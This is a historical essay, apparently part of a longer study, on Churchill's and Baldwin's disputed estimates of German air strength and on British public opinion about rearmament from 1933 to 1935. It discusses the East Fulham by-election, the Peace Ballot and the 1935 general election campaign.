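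Churchill raised the subject publicly on 28 November. He had sent Baldwin his main points the week before so that the government's experts could check them. According to Hansard (1934), he said that Germany had a secret air force which was "rapidly approaching equality with our own". He predicted that if both countries kept to their existing programmes, the German force would be at least as strong as Britain's in a year, nearly 50 per cent stronger by the end of 1936, and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He did not believe that war was imminent.

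Churchill also suggested why ministers had said so little until then. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have military aircraft, so a minister who gave figures for them would be accusing a great power of breaking the treaty and would have to prove it. Churchill thought this caution had been natural but that the time for it was over. Although he was the government's leading critic, his explanation for its silence had nothing to do with British voters.

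Baldwin answered that Germany probably had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft of all types. Britain had 880 in the regular first line alone, 560 of them at home, and a much larger number in reserve or in training units. He said that Germany's real strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe, and that in a year Britain would still have a margin there of nearly 50 per cent. He saw "no ground at this moment for undue alarm and still less for panic", though he found grounds for "very grave anxiety" in the longer term. He promised that the government would not accept inferiority to any air force Germany might raise.

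Baldwin, not Churchill, was right about Germany's air strength at the time. German records studied after the war show that at the end of 1934 Germany had 565 military aircraft of types suitable for front-line use, many of them without engines or other necessary parts. It had 22 squadrons on paper, with only 146 aircraft between them.

The forecasts are harder to judge. Baldwin's margin of nearly 50 per cent matched the Air Ministry's information for 1 October 1935. But he was speaking of "this time next year", which meant late November, and the ministry expected Germany to grow from 576 aircraft to 900 in the last three months of that year. He also said he could not look further ahead than two years. Some members took this as a forecast of British superiority until November 1936, and he did not correct them.

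Baldwin had reason to know better, because the figures in an appendix to a paper he had signed on 16 July implied that Britain would lose its lead long before Germany completed the second stage. He later complained in private that nobody had given him the full details of that stage, and they did reach the Committee of Imperial Defence only two days after the debate. But he had known since the summer that more expansion would follow.

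Baldwin told the House that Britain had just under 690 first-line aircraft at home, counting the part-time squadrons, and would add about 300 to its total by the end of 1936. Even if all the new aircraft stayed at home, the home force would number only about 990. According to the Air Ministry's information, Germany would have 1,368 by October 1936, or 1,026 on the stricter count. On these figures, the German force would be somewhere between roughly equal to Britain's home force and almost 40 per cent larger, at about the time when Churchill expected it to be nearly 50 per cent larger. Baldwin called Churchill's figures for 1937 "considerably exaggerated". He was justified in saying that nobody could know, but he gave the House a more reassuring picture of 1936 than his advisers' figures supported.

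### Hitler's claim and Baldwin's admission

In March 1935 Germany announced that it was creating a military air force. Late that month Simon and Eden visited Berlin, where Hitler told them that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air.

Hitler's claim was false, and the Air Ministry had secret information that contradicted it. German officials at first denied that Hitler could have said anything so inaccurate. When British diplomats pressed for an explanation, General Milch of the German Air Ministry admitted that Hitler had made the statement, but said that Hitler had been thinking of some 800 or 850 aircraft and meant only a rough comparison. TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* (1935) reported that in May the air minister, Lord Londonderry, gave Britain's first-line strength at home as 580.

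According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, Churchill's confident predictions and the confusion over what Baldwin had forecast in November had shaken ministers' faith in the Air Staff's sources, so they did not trust their own experts over Hitler. On 2 May MacDonald told the Commons that German strength was "considerably in excess" of the estimates ministers had given the year before (Hansard, 1935). He called this a grave fact and said that Baldwin's pledge stood.

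Churchill replied that it stood "only as a declaration". He said that Britain had certainly lost parity already, in both numbers and quality, and that Germany would be at least three or four times as strong by the end of the year. Only six weeks earlier, he noted, the junior air minister had assured the House of a substantial British lead. The only change he could find since then was Hitler's remark to Simon. He added that "we have not always been accustomed" to depending on the rulers of other states for information.

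On 22 May 1935, Baldwin told the Commons that nothing he had learned since November made him doubt the figure he had then given for German aircraft (Hansard, *Defence Policy*, 1935). But he admitted, "Where I was wrong was in my estimate of the future ..." He said that neither he nor his advisers had known how quickly German production was accelerating. They had heard rumours but could get no facts, and the only facts he could now give the House came from Hitler.

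Baldwin relied on a boast that his own Air Staff disbelieved when he admitted to a mistake in his forecast for the coming year. The official historian considers that forecast sound up to 1 October 1935. Baldwin's statements about the period after that date were doubtful, and he did not mention the paper of July 1934. As in November 1936, his frankness harmed him without making the record clearer.

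The admission came with a new programme, Scheme C. Baldwin conceded that it was "always difficult to know what parity is". Hitler had said he wanted parity with France, so the government estimated the French first line, left out those in the Far East, and arrived at a target of about 1,500 aircraft. In June a ministerial sub-committee found the threat scarcely different from the one its predecessors had foreseen in 1934. The government had meant its first expansion scheme to deter Germany, but in the official historian's words it seemed to have "frightened no one but themselves and some of their compatriots".

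### How accurate were Churchill's figures?

The table compares the public estimates with what later research established. The last column is based on the official history, which for spring 1935 contains a judgment of Hitler's claim but no aircraft count.

| Date | British ministers | Churchill | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1934 | 600 to 1,000 military aircraft of all types | "Rapidly approaching equality" with Britain | 565 aircraft of first-line types, many incomplete; 146 in squadrons |
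| Spring 1935 | 800 to 850 first-line aircraft, on Hitler's word | Already ahead of Britain's home force in numbers and quality | Hitler's claim of parity "certainly not justified" |

Churchill overstated Germany's strength in November 1934. In spring 1935 ministers accepted Hitler's claim of parity, and Churchill claimed more than Hitler had. His forecast for the end of that year was worse. Even the editor of the reprinted speech calls it "unduly pessimistic in point of time", because German production slowed after its initial jump.

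Churchill's defenders have relied more on his long-range predictions. Martin Gilbert, his official biographer, argued that these were right and that Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft when war broke out in September 1939. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, rejects this and puts the figure at 2,893 serviceable first-line combat aircraft. Some of the difference may arise because Overy's figure excludes aircraft under repair, but Gilbert's is almost 50% higher.

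In November 1934 Churchill said that Germany would overtake Britain in the air within about two years unless Britain did more. The Air Ministry's secret figures implied something similar. He was right about the trend, but his numbers made the danger look closer than it was. They still helped to persuade ministers to enlarge the air force in 1935, as accurate numbers might have done.

### From too little alarm to too much

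The intelligence that ministers relied on changed in character during the decade. In *The Ultimate Enemy*, a study of British intelligence first published in 1985, Wark (2010) argues that faulty assessments of Germany did much to shape appeasement. He divides this history into four periods.

From 1933 to 1935 German secrecy made information scarce, and British intelligence underestimated how far and how fast Germany would expand. A calmer interval followed in 1935 and 1936. From the autumn of 1936 until Munich, the services saw Germany as ready for total war and exaggerated its strength and efficiency. In the last year of peace, confidence returned, but Wark thinks it was belated and misplaced.

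Officials had named Germany as the enemy by early 1934, but Wark thinks they misunderstood what kind of threat it was. They paid more attention to the quantity of German arms than to their quality. Each service had its own intelligence branch and rivalries, and the Air Ministry and the Foreign Office distrusted each other bitterly. The Industrial Intelligence Centre, which studied the German economy, gave clear warnings from the beginning. But its reports first frightened ministers and later strengthened the case for conciliating Hitler.

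The air figures of 1934 fit this account only partly. Baldwin's estimate of how many aircraft Germany had at the time was, if anything, too high. The early underestimates were of Germany's eventual aims, which were harder to discover and perhaps not yet fixed. Wark also worked without the records of the Secret Intelligence Service, so he may not have seen everything that ministers saw.

His account bears on the charge against Baldwin because it contradicts the usual picture of a government that knew the worst and hid it. Before the 1935 election, ministers had been correctly warned of the German threat in general terms, but the details were uncertain. The gloomiest official estimates came later, when Britain was already rearming, and some ministers took them as a reason to avoid war for as long as possible.

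### How much time was left?

Officials disagreed about the General Staff's date of 1938 or 1939. After Hitler's boast, the Air Staff drafted a cautious revision of the expansion plan, Scheme B, assuming that Germany would not be ready for war, and did not intend it, before 1942. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had secret information of his own. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, quotes him as responding that any plan which failed to provide security by 1938 was "inadequate and blind". He also reminded his colleagues of Baldwin's promise of March 1934.

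Ministers chose the faster Scheme C, which was to enlarge the air force by the spring of 1937, but they did not apply that date to the rest of the air defences. A committee of officers had asked for 456 anti-aircraft guns and 2,160 searchlights, and the Air Staff wanted them all in place by 1942. In the summer of 1935 the government approved a first instalment of 136 guns and 1,008 searchlights. These were due by the spring of 1940, three years after the aircraft they were meant to work with.

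The choice of date mattered more than most of the argument about numbers. If Germany could not fight before 1942, Britain had time to wait for better aircraft and spread the cost, but if Germany could fight in 1938, the government had already lost much time when Baldwin made his admission. The planning ministers ordered in late July 1935 finally took the spring of 1939 as its date, which was within the range the General Staff had given them nearly a year and a half earlier.

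## Were British voters against rearmament in 1933 to 1935?

There is no direct measure of what British voters thought about rearmament in these years, because regular opinion polls began only in 1937 and no vote or canvass before the general election of November 1935 had asked the public separately about the size of the armed forces. Ministers had to guess from by-elections, newspapers, party meetings and, from late 1934, the early returns of the Peace Ballot, a huge unofficial canvass on the League of Nations and disarmament. There is good evidence that a great many people wanted peace, supported the League and hoped for disarmament by agreement, but much weaker evidence that they would have voted out a government for rearming.

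### The by-election at East Fulham

Baldwin's main evidence in 1936 was the East Fulham by-election of 25 October 1933, which he said the government had lost by about 7,000 votes "on no issue but the pacifist". Labour's majority was 4,840, so he overstated the margin by about 45 per cent. In *Interpreting East Fulham*, the historian Martin Ceadel compares the result with the three nearest general elections. The percentages here are calculated from his vote figures.

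| Election | Conservative | Labour | Liberal | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 general election | 15,130 (44.4%) | 13,425 (39.4%) | 5,551 (16.3%) | 66.8% |
| 1931 general election | 23,438 (68.6%) | 8,917 (26.1%) | 1,788 (5.2%) | 66.1% |
| 1933 by-election | 12,950 (42.1%) | 17,790 (57.9%) | no candidate | 59.5% |
| 1935 general election | 18,743 (51.4%) | 17,689 (48.6%) | no candidate | 71.9% |

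Swing is the average of one party's loss and the other's gain in vote share. Between 1931 and 1933 the Conservative share fell by 26.5 points and Labour's rose by 31.8, an enormous swing of 29.1 points. But the 1931 election took place in a financial panic, just after the Labour government had collapsed, and Labour did unusually badly. Ceadel thinks 1929 is the better guide to the constituency, and the swing from 1929 to 1933 was 10.4 points. Nearly two-thirds of the swing since 1931 therefore only reversed the swing to the Conservatives in 1931.

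The Conservatives had held the seat since it was created in 1918, but it was not safe. They won it by 1,705 votes in 1929. No Liberal stood in 1933, and Labour's share of the vote was more than 18 points higher than in 1929, while the Conservatives' share was only about two points lower.

In 1935 Labour's vote fell by just 101, but the Conservatives gained 5,793 votes and took the seat back. Nobody can trace individual voters through these totals, and some people no doubt changed sides in each direction. Still, the simplest explanation is that several thousand Conservatives stayed at home in 1933 and voted in 1935. They may have stayed at home because they feared war, but they may equally have disliked the candidate.

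### Peace, housing or a bad candidate?

Historians agree that in the 1933 Fulham East by-election Conservatives abstained, Labour supporters turned out in strength and many Liberals voted Labour. They disagree about the reasons. Ceadel describes a basic split between historians who think the international crisis decided the result and those who look to conditions at home. Richard Heller and Tom Stannage each published a long article on the by-election in 1971, and Otte's *Fulham East 1933* (2025) is a chapter on it in a collection on British by-elections.

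The first argument that peace was the main issue is the timing of the vote, which came eleven days after Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference in the middle of the campaign. The Labour candidate, John Wilmot, called his Conservative opponent, Alderman W. J. Waldron, a warmonger. Waldron made this easier by attacking the League of Nations, which most Conservatives took care to praise. After the count, Wilmot declared that the British people were demanding an end to war and wanted their government to lead the world towards general disarmament. *Labour Victory* (1933), a cabled report in New Zealand's Evening Post, carried his words under the heading "Disarmament the issue".

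The Liberals had no candidate of their own, and their local association sent both candidates a questionnaire. A week before polling, it advised Liberals to vote for Wilmot because it considered disarmament "of vital importance". J. H. Greenwood, who had stood for the Liberals in 1929 and 1931, spoke on disarmament from Wilmot's platform.

That left Wilmot free to talk about food prices and housing. He had inspected the borough's housing himself and compared it with the Conservative council's plans. Waldron was a local property owner, which put him on the defensive, and as a former mayor he had to answer for wage cuts the council had imposed on its staff in 1931. The Liberal *News Chronicle* wrote that the main issue was peace and, in the same article, that East Fulham had voted for "better houses, not bigger battleships".

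Ceadel reports that every account treats East Fulham as an extreme case of a disastrous candidate with a weak organisation losing to an outstanding candidate with strong support. The local Conservatives had quarrelled over choosing Waldron, and party headquarters backed him only half-heartedly because of his hard line against self-government for India. Late in the campaign he put out a leaflet attacking Wilmot's links with a shareholders' association as unfitting for a socialist. This probably helped Wilmot with middle-class voters, because the association was known for protecting small investors from fraudulent company promoters. George Lansbury, the Labour leader, and several of his senior colleagues came to speak for Wilmot.

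Ceadel's own explanation combines these. He argues that Waldron failed to get Conservatives to the polls, Wilmot got out nearly everyone who might vote Labour, and most Liberals voted for Wilmot, chiefly because of disarmament.

A rough calculation suggests how much the Liberals mattered. Wilmot polled 4,365 more votes than Labour had in 1929, when 5,551 people voted Liberal. If all the extra votes came from Liberals, and those Liberals had instead divided evenly between the two candidates, as the *Times* reporter expected, Wilmot would still have won by 475 votes. On this assumption, disarmament explains most of his majority but was not needed for his victory. The estimate is crude because it ignores voters who had died, moved or changed their minds since 1929, and because fear of war may have brought out some Labour voters or kept some Conservatives at home. Even so, it makes the claim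 that there was "no issue but the pacifist" look wrong.

Alexander (1986), in *The Fulham story*, a letter to The Spectator, went much further. He thought it improbable that voters faced with a controversial landlord had suddenly turned to foreign policy, and he called the story a convenient excuse, found afterwards, for inertia over rearmament. He had a point about the landlord, but his claim that Baldwin's only evidence was that Wilmot was an eloquent pacifist overlooks the Liberals' advice to their voters and misdescribes Wilmot. Pugh (1980) points out in *Pacifism and Politics in Britain, 1931–1935* that Wilmot believed in collective security and took the same line on foreign policy as Hugh Dalton, who later wanted Labour to back rearmament.

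Even voters who chose Wilmot because they wanted peace had no rearmament programme to vote against. In October 1933 the government was still at the Disarmament Conference, and the Defence Requirements Committee first met nearly three weeks after the poll. A vote for Wilmot might have meant that the government should try harder for disarmament, but it does not show what the same voter would have thought of more fighter squadrons after the conference had failed.

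### Was East Fulham unusual?

The government was losing ground well before Hitler came to power. In April 1932 Arthur Greenwood, a former minister of health, won Wakefield, in Yorkshire, for Labour. His opponents tried to blame him for the means test, which reduced or stopped benefit for unemployed people whose households had other income. The Society for the Study of Labour History's *The beginning of a flowing tide for Labour* (2022) suggests that his Housing Act of 1930 may have mattered more to voters. That July Labour also took Wednesbury, in the industrial Midlands, although The Spectator's *Bye-Election Changes* dismissed the Labour candidate as "a routine trade union official".

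The closest parallel comes from Liverpool in January 1933, days before Hitler became chancellor. The Conservatives held the seat, but their majority fell from 13,144 to 2,786. The Spectator (1933) noted that their vote had dropped by nearly 9,000 while Labour's had risen by only 1,500, and attributed that rise to unemployment and the means test. Conservative voters had stayed at home in Liverpool too, and the German crisis cannot have been the reason there.

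East Fulham was the fourth seat Labour had taken in 24 by-elections since 1931. According to Ceadel, it was also the first and most dramatic of six bad results for the government within five weeks, and the only one in which the government lost the seat. A war scare could explain these results, since all six polls came after Germany had left the Disarmament Conference, but so could two years of unemployment and cuts in social services.

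The local elections a week later suggest that conditions at home mattered more. The Auckland Star's *Sweeping Wins* (1933) reported that Labour had gained 172 seats and lost five in the first hundred English and Welsh towns to declare. Town councils built houses and had no say over armaments. The Otago Daily Times' *British Politics* (1933) reported a suggestion that these gains proved the East Fulham result was not a one-off. If so, East Fulham was partly an ordinary mid-term protest against the government, made larger by a poor candidate and a fortnight of frightening events abroad.

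### Pacifists and supporters of the League

Baldwin said that pacifist feeling in 1933 and 1934 was probably stronger than at any time since the war. This is more plausible if he meant a general longing for peace than if he meant opposition to all war. Pugh estimates that the groups opposed to all war together had at most about 25,000 members in the 1920s, mainly conscientious objectors from the First World War and their sympathisers. They grew quickly in the next decade, and the Peace Pledge Union, founded in 1934, had 130,000 members by the eve of the Second World War. Even then it was much smaller than the League of Nations Union, the main British society supporting the League, had been at the end of 1934, when it had nearly 400,000 paid-up members.

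The two movements shared speakers and platforms but disagreed about force. When Japan attacked Shanghai in 1932, some supporters of the League wanted to put economic pressure on Japan. At an emergency meeting of the League of Nations Union, pacifists demanded an assurance that such pressure would not lead to war. Three well-known preachers proposed instead that unarmed volunteers stand between the two armies. About 320 people offered to go, including a brigadier-general.

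Pugh argues that the peace movement was united only on the surface, and that its internal quarrels stopped parties and pressure groups from working out clear policies. Labour gave way for a time to the campaigners who wanted to resist any war. Public opinion was hard for ministers to judge because a crowd at a peace meeting might include both people who would refuse to fight for any cause and people who expected Britain to help stop an aggressor. The second group could in principle accept a stronger navy or air force if they believed the government would use it for the League.

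### How the Peace Ballot worked

The Peace Ballot grew out of a local survey. In January 1934 the editor of the *Ilford Recorder*, a newspaper on the edge of London, used some 500 volunteers to collect his readers' and neighbours' views on the League of Nations. About 25,000 people replied. The results impressed Lord Cecil, a former Conservative minister who was president of the League of Nations Union, and he proposed repeating the survey across the country.

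Cecil chaired a new National Declaration Committee, on which 38 societies agreed to co-operate, including churches, women's organisations and peace groups. *The Peace Ballot* (Livingstone, Johnston and colleagues, 1935), the committee's own history, describes its work. Labour and the Liberals gave official approval. The Conservative Party took no national position, but many of its MPs supported the canvass, as did Inskip, the future defence minister.

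About half a million volunteers, most of them women, delivered forms to people's homes, returned to collect them and then helped count the answers. Everyone over 18 in a household could answer, and each person signed. A typical volunteer visited 30 or 40 houses, often more than once. Headquarters told volunteers to explain the questions without pressing for a particular answer.

The first village returned its Peace Ballot forms in November 1934. Most areas finished by May 1935, and the organisers announced the final result in late June. In all, 11,559,165 people took part, more than twice as many as the organisers had hoped for. They made up 37.9 per cent of the adult population, although canvassers never reached some districts. The organisers thought that about half of the people who received a form filled it in.

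### The answers

There were five questions, the last in two parts. The table shortens their wording and uses the final totals. The last two columns give the Yes vote as a share of those who said Yes or No, then as a share of everyone who took part.

| Question | Yes | No | Yes, of those answering | Yes, of all taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Should Britain stay in the League? | 11,090,387 | 355,883 | 96.9% | 95.9% |
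| 2. All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 10,470,489 | 862,775 | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| 3. All-round abolition of national military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 9,533,558 | 1,689,786 | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| 4. An international ban on making and selling arms for private profit? | 10,417,329 | 775,415 | 93.1% | 90.1% |
| 5a. If one nation insists on attacking another, should the rest combine to stop it by economic and non-military measures? | 10,027,608 | 635,074 | 94.0% | 86.8% |
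| 5b. And, if necessary, by military measures? | 6,784,368 | 2,351,981 | 74.3% | 58.7% |

The choice of denominator matters most for question 5b. Nearly 6.8 million people said Yes to military measures and 2.4 million said No, so support among those who answered was 74.3 per cent. But another 2.4 million left the question blank, some 41,000 gave unclear answers and about 17,000 wrote that they accepted the Christian pacifist position. Including these people lowers support to 58.7 per cent, which is still a majority.

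When Cecil presented the results to Baldwin in July 1935, he told him that people had favoured military sanctions by three to one, according to the government's record in The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*. This more favourable figure is correct if one ignores the blanks, but more than 3.2 million people had said Yes to economic measures without saying Yes to military ones. The Conservatives had objected to that pair of answers while the canvass was still going on, calling it a policy of bluff.

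### Why the Ballot was not an opinion poll

The organisers of the Peace Ballot tried to reach everybody and counted whoever replied, whereas an opinion poll asks a sample chosen to resemble the whole population. People who cared about the League were more likely to fill in the form, and the volunteers who brought it came largely from societies that supported the League. Turnout depended heavily on local effort, and ranged from 86.6 per cent of adults in Montgomery, in Wales, to 7.8 per cent in the lowest constituency.

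People also answered under some social pressure. The organisers promised to publish only totals, but several members of a family signed the same sheet and a volunteer collected it. In Maryport, in the north of England, a canvasser got a housewife's form on the twentieth visit by telling her that her neighbours had all signed and were watching from their windows. Early publicity carried the heading "Peace or War?", which the organisers dropped because they accepted that it caused misunderstanding.

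The percentages barely changed as millions of answers came in. For the League question, they stayed between 96.9 and 97.2 per cent. Walter Ashley, who wrote the statistical part of the official history, was impressed by this and thought it showed that people had considered the questions carefully and arrived at similar views. But the results would have been just as steady if League supporters everywhere had been more likely to reply. A large number of replies reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

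A rough check is to compare places where many people took part with places where few did. More than 60 per cent of people answered in Wales, according to *A Vote for Peace* (2014), a history by the peace campaign Arming All Sides, compared with 29.3 per cent in London. If most of the people who ignored the form had been hostile to the League, support should have been lower in Wales, where the canvassers reached more of them. But 97.8 per cent of Welsh participants wanted to stay in the League, against 94.3 per cent in London, and support for military measures was about the same in both. This is not conclusive, because Wales had a strong chapel tradition, which favoured the League, but it does suggest that the majorities were more than an effect of who replied.

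The larger problem is that the organisers did not ask whether Britain should build more aircraft if other countries refused to disarm. Question 2 was about arms reductions by all countries together, and the organisers stressed that none of the questions concerned disarming alone. The government had spent two years at Geneva seeking an agreement of this kind. A voter could say Yes to all six parts and support the air programme of July 1934 without contradiction.

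The wording of question 5 probably mattered a good deal too. In the Ilford trial, people had voted on whether they agreed with Britain's promise in the Locarno Treaty to help France or Germany if one attacked the other. Only 5,898 supported it and 18,498 opposed it, a Yes vote of 24 per cent. The national committee replaced this with a general question about aggression that named no country or treaty. Livingstone and her colleagues say openly that the change turned a large majority against into large majorities in favour. Ilford was one suburb and the national canvass came later, so the gap between 24 and 74 per cent does not measure the effect of wording alone. But people were evidently much happier to endorse collective security in general than to defend a particular frontier.

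Ilford is better evidence for Baldwin than anything in the national result, because three in four respondents there rejected the Locarno promise, which was part of the official case for a larger army. But people could oppose Locarno without opposing arms. Pugh notes that Lord Rothermere's newspapers also wanted to abandon the treaty, arguing that Britain got nothing in return. Somebody who wanted a strong air force at home and no commitments abroad would also have answered No.

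The Peace Ballot came too late to explain what ministers did in 1934. They cut the army's share of the defence programme and announced the new squadrons that July, four months before the first answers came in. The organisers had fewer than half a million answers by the end of the year, and between two and three million by early March 1935, when ministers called for more arms in the White Paper. Even if the Ballot frightened ministers, it did not stop them from planning, since the government ordered the new defence plans for 1939 in late July 1935, within days of receiving Cecil's deputation.

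### How politicians and historians have read the Ballot

People drew opposite lessons from the result almost at once. The Churchill Archives Centre quotes the *Birmingham Post*, Baldwin's favourite newspaper, which took the answers to question 5 as proof that a peace-loving nation "still believes in a need to resort to arms". Churchill later said much the same in *The Gathering Storm*. He called the policy in question 5 "positive and courageous" and thought a government could have followed it with overwhelming national support. This reading is hard to reconcile with the popular memory of the Ballot as a pacifist demonstration. It also suited Churchill's argument that the public would have followed a bolder leader.

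In a 1980 article, Ceadel called the Peace Ballot the first British referendum, and he did not regard it as a vote for pacifism. But he thought there was much truth in Conservative critics' complaints about its questions and leaflets. On his account, historians should take the Ballot seriously as political participation but be careful about inferring what the participants meant.

Helen McCarthy studies the debate over the Peace Ballot more than the opinions it recorded. In *Democratizing British Foreign Policy* (2010), she traces the organisers' hopes to an older campaign to bring diplomacy under public control. Her later book, *The British People and the League of Nations*, treats the Ballot as a struggle over what "public opinion" was and who could claim to speak for it. Supporters of the Ballot believed that ordinary people could judge foreign policy if it was explained to them, while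 critics thought it reckless to let volunteers collect opinions on such a delicate subject. The turnout seemed to vindicate the Ballot's supporters, but many League supporters shared the critics' doubts, and the public's response to Italy's attack on Abyssinia later in 1935 wavered.

McCarthy's approach explains why so many people took part, which matters for judging the result. They filled in the form at home and could discuss it with their families, and women did much of the organising. But it does not show that the Ballot changed policy. Peter Yearwood, reviewing the book for Reviews in History, objects that British leaders supported the League for their own reasons and that ministers and officials usually still made the decisions. McCarthy replied that diplomatic historians had already studied those decisions, and that she was asking how a mass electorate took part in politics. Both positions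 are reasonable, but Yearwood's objection matters more for the history of rearmament.

### What voters wanted and what ministers believed

Most politically active people in 1933 to 1935 seem to have wanted Britain to stay in the League and reach a disarmament agreement. Many accepted in principle the use of force against an aggressor, but fewer would have accepted a definite promise to fight. Strict pacifists were a small minority. A government that asked for a large army to send to France would probably have met strong resistance. There is much less reason to think voters would have rejected modest spending on air defence, and ministers enlarged the air force twice before the 1935 election without obvious electoral damage.

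Later polls cannot show what British voters thought about rearmament in 1933 to 1935. Gallup's British institute started work in 1937, when Germany had already occupied the Rhineland and British rearmament was well under way, and these were the kind of events that change opinions on armaments.

Ministers could have sincerely believed that voters opposed rearmament even if they were mistaken. Pugh states that Baldwin and the Conservative headquarters thought pacifism had been the main issue at East Fulham. His sources include the memoirs and papers of J. C. C. Davidson, a close friend of Baldwin's and a former party chairman. Conservatives therefore probably drew this lesson from East Fulham, but there is no known comment by Baldwin from the time, so it is unclear how much it influenced him before 1936.

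Labour's Dalton also thought the government might have lost a general election. Less than three weeks before Baldwin's speech in November 1936, he wrote in the *New Statesman* that East Fulham had revealed a tide which "might easily have carried us to victory" if a general election had come soon afterwards. Ceadel quotes this as anticipating Baldwin's judgment. Dalton had no wish to help Baldwin, although he naturally liked to think that Labour had nearly won. He also said that Wilmot's personal qualities had increased the majority. Baldwin's argument required more than a possible defeat. It required that the government would lose because of rearmament, and the by-elections gave little support for that.

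Politicians of the time were not especially good at reading by-elections. Britain's first by-election opinion poll was held in the neighbouring seat of West Fulham in 1938. Pack recounts in *The first by-election opinion poll got it right* that pundits widely expected the Conservatives to hold the seat, but the poll put Labour ahead, and Labour won by 52 per cent to 48. In 1933 ministers had only the kind of evidence the pundits used, and they were using it to answer a harder question than who would win.

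## What were voters told about rearmament at the 1935 election?

Voters heard in 1935 that the government wanted stronger armed forces. Ministers made the case in a White Paper in March and repeated it in the autumn, and Labour candidates warned of rearmament throughout the campaign. But ministers did not say how large the programme would be, and when Labour called it vast, Baldwin promised that there would be no great armaments.

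### The White Paper of March 1935

Ramsay MacDonald, who was still prime minister, initialled the White Paper. In it, ministers wrote that Britain could not rely on existing international arrangements to protect it from an aggressor. They named Germany as a country that was rearming and teaching its young people to think of war, and concluded that Britain still needed arms to preserve peace.

Labour moved a vote of censure on 11 March. According to Hansard (1935), Clement Attlee, then the party's deputy leader, called the paper "a very deplorable document". He objected that ministers had described the League as "a piece of machinery" and had not mentioned its Covenant or collective security. He also thought it extraordinary to publish an attack on Germany just as the foreign secretary was about to visit Berlin. Attlee said Labour detested Hitlerism and had protested against German rearmament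 from the beginning. But he thought national defence was an illusion now that bombers could fly across Europe in a day, and he accused ministers of deceiving the country by pretending that anti-aircraft guns would protect it. He wanted a world force to replace national forces.

The government easily defeated Attlee's censure motion, by 424 votes to 79 according to *Censure Motion Defeated*, a press report of the debate. The House then voted 412 to 78 for an amendment by Sir Austen Chamberlain, a former foreign secretary and Neville's half-brother, that approved the government's policy. The Spectator (1935) found the debate unsatisfactory but thought Baldwin and Sir Austen had convinced most of the House that the large increases in the service budgets were inevitable.

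Baldwin also warned that more increases would follow. The Ashburton Guardian's *Desire for Peace* (1935), a report from later that month, reports him saying that the government would have to ask for the same amount the next year and perhaps the year after. This was a considerable understatement, as defence spending rose by £23 million in 1935-36 and £49 million in 1936-37.

### Baldwin asks for power to rearm

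Italy invaded Abyssinia in early October, and the League began to organise economic sanctions. Ministers now had a new argument for rearmament, because the British navy would have to do most of the fighting if Italy retaliated. In a London speech quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Peace and Defence* (1935), Neville Chamberlain said that the known weaknesses of Britain's defences had "seriously impaired our influence for peace".

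Baldwin made his main statement in the Commons on 23 October. He said the crisis had shown that the forces must be stronger "in the interests of world peace" (Hansard, 1935). He said he wanted to strengthen them "within the framework of the League", not to rearm against any particular country. He supported collective security, but said he would not be responsible for any government if voters denied him the power "to remedy the deficiencies which have accrued" since the war.

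James Maxton, of the small Independent Labour Party, called out that Baldwin had been in office for four years. Baldwin replied that one weakness of a democracy was that "until it is right up against it it will never face the truth". He made almost the same excuse a year later, in the speech that ruined his reputation.

Baldwin also announced that day that the country would vote on 14 November. The reasons he gave for the date, recorded in Hansard (1935), were practical. He ruled out spring and summer because of the budget, August and September because of holidays, and December because of the Christmas trade. He expected a lull in foreign affairs over the next three weeks and could not promise one in January. He did not mention whether voters were ready for rearmament, although he later suggested that he had timed the election with that in mind. He may have had both motives, but only the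 practical one is on record from the time.

In his opening broadcast two days later, Baldwin gave more detail about the navy than about anything else. The United Press Association's *British Elections* reports him saying that Britain had only three capital ships (its largest warships) built since the war and that many of its cruisers were obsolete. He did not want "huge forces". He warned listeners that his opponents would exaggerate the programme's size and cost, and said their figures would be guesswork because the government was still examining the question.

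According to the Bodleian Libraries, the Conservatives relied on a joint manifesto with their partners, *A Call to the Nation*, and issued none of their own. Giles (1976), in *An Analysis of the Parliamentary Opposition*, quotes its passage on defence. The three party leaders admitted that the forces' condition was "not satisfactory" and said that in the next few years they must repair gaps that had built up over a decade. They promised to limit the programme strictly to what the safety of the Empire and Britain's obligations to the League required.

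A voter who read that passage would have known the government meant to spend more on arms for several years. But the word "gaps" suggests repairs to an existing force, and the government was working on something larger.

### "No great armaments"

On 31 October, two weeks before the poll, Baldwin spoke to the Peace Society in London, mostly about the League. British Official Wireless' *Britain Leaders Speak in Unison* quotes him as then saying, "I give you my word that there will not be any great armaments." A United Press Association report has "any great armaments programme".

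Both reports explain the pledge as a response to Labour. Canvassers in the industrial districts had heard a rumour that a government victory would quickly lead to war, and Labour had seized on the arms programme as its strongest issue.

The phrase "no great armaments" was vague. Baldwin may have meant that Britain would not join an arms race like the one before 1914, or that it would not raise a mass army. In a newsreel, whose transcript survives as *Baldwin's Speech*, he gave a softer assurance that the programme would be "no more than is sufficient" to make the country safe and meet its obligations. Almost any programme could meet that standard if ministers thought it necessary. But an audience at the Peace Society would reasonably have taken "no great armaments" to mean that the increase would be modest.

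The Evening Post's *Baldwin's Pledge* (1935) reports that, a few days before the poll, Baldwin also assured voters that defence spending would not hold up social improvement.

### Two ways to fight the election

According to Williamson, Neville Chamberlain proposed making defence the dominant and clear-cut issue of the campaign, but Baldwin preferred to present arms "more palatably" as support for Britain's international obligations.

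Under Chamberlain's plan, if the government won on defence, nobody could later say that it had hidden its intentions or lacked authority. Labour was also weak on defence. Delegates at its conference in early October had voted heavily for sanctions against Italy, and its pacifist leader, George Lansbury, had resigned a few days later. Attlee replaced him only weeks before the election. A campaign about defence would also leave less time for unemployment and the depressed industrial districts, where the government's record was easier to attack. The risk was that Labour would call the government a party of war and that voters who supported the League would believe it.

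Baldwin's approach reduced that risk. Giles cites the historian C. L. Mowat's remark that the Conservatives had stolen their opponents' clothes. All three parties now declared support for the League, so Labour could only protest that Baldwin's support was insincere. The League of Nations Union collected the views of candidates in 567 constituencies and found that 550 of the winners favoured keeping up collective pressure on Italy. But Baldwin's approach also made his mandate vaguer, because people who voted for the League had not necessarily voted for rearmament.

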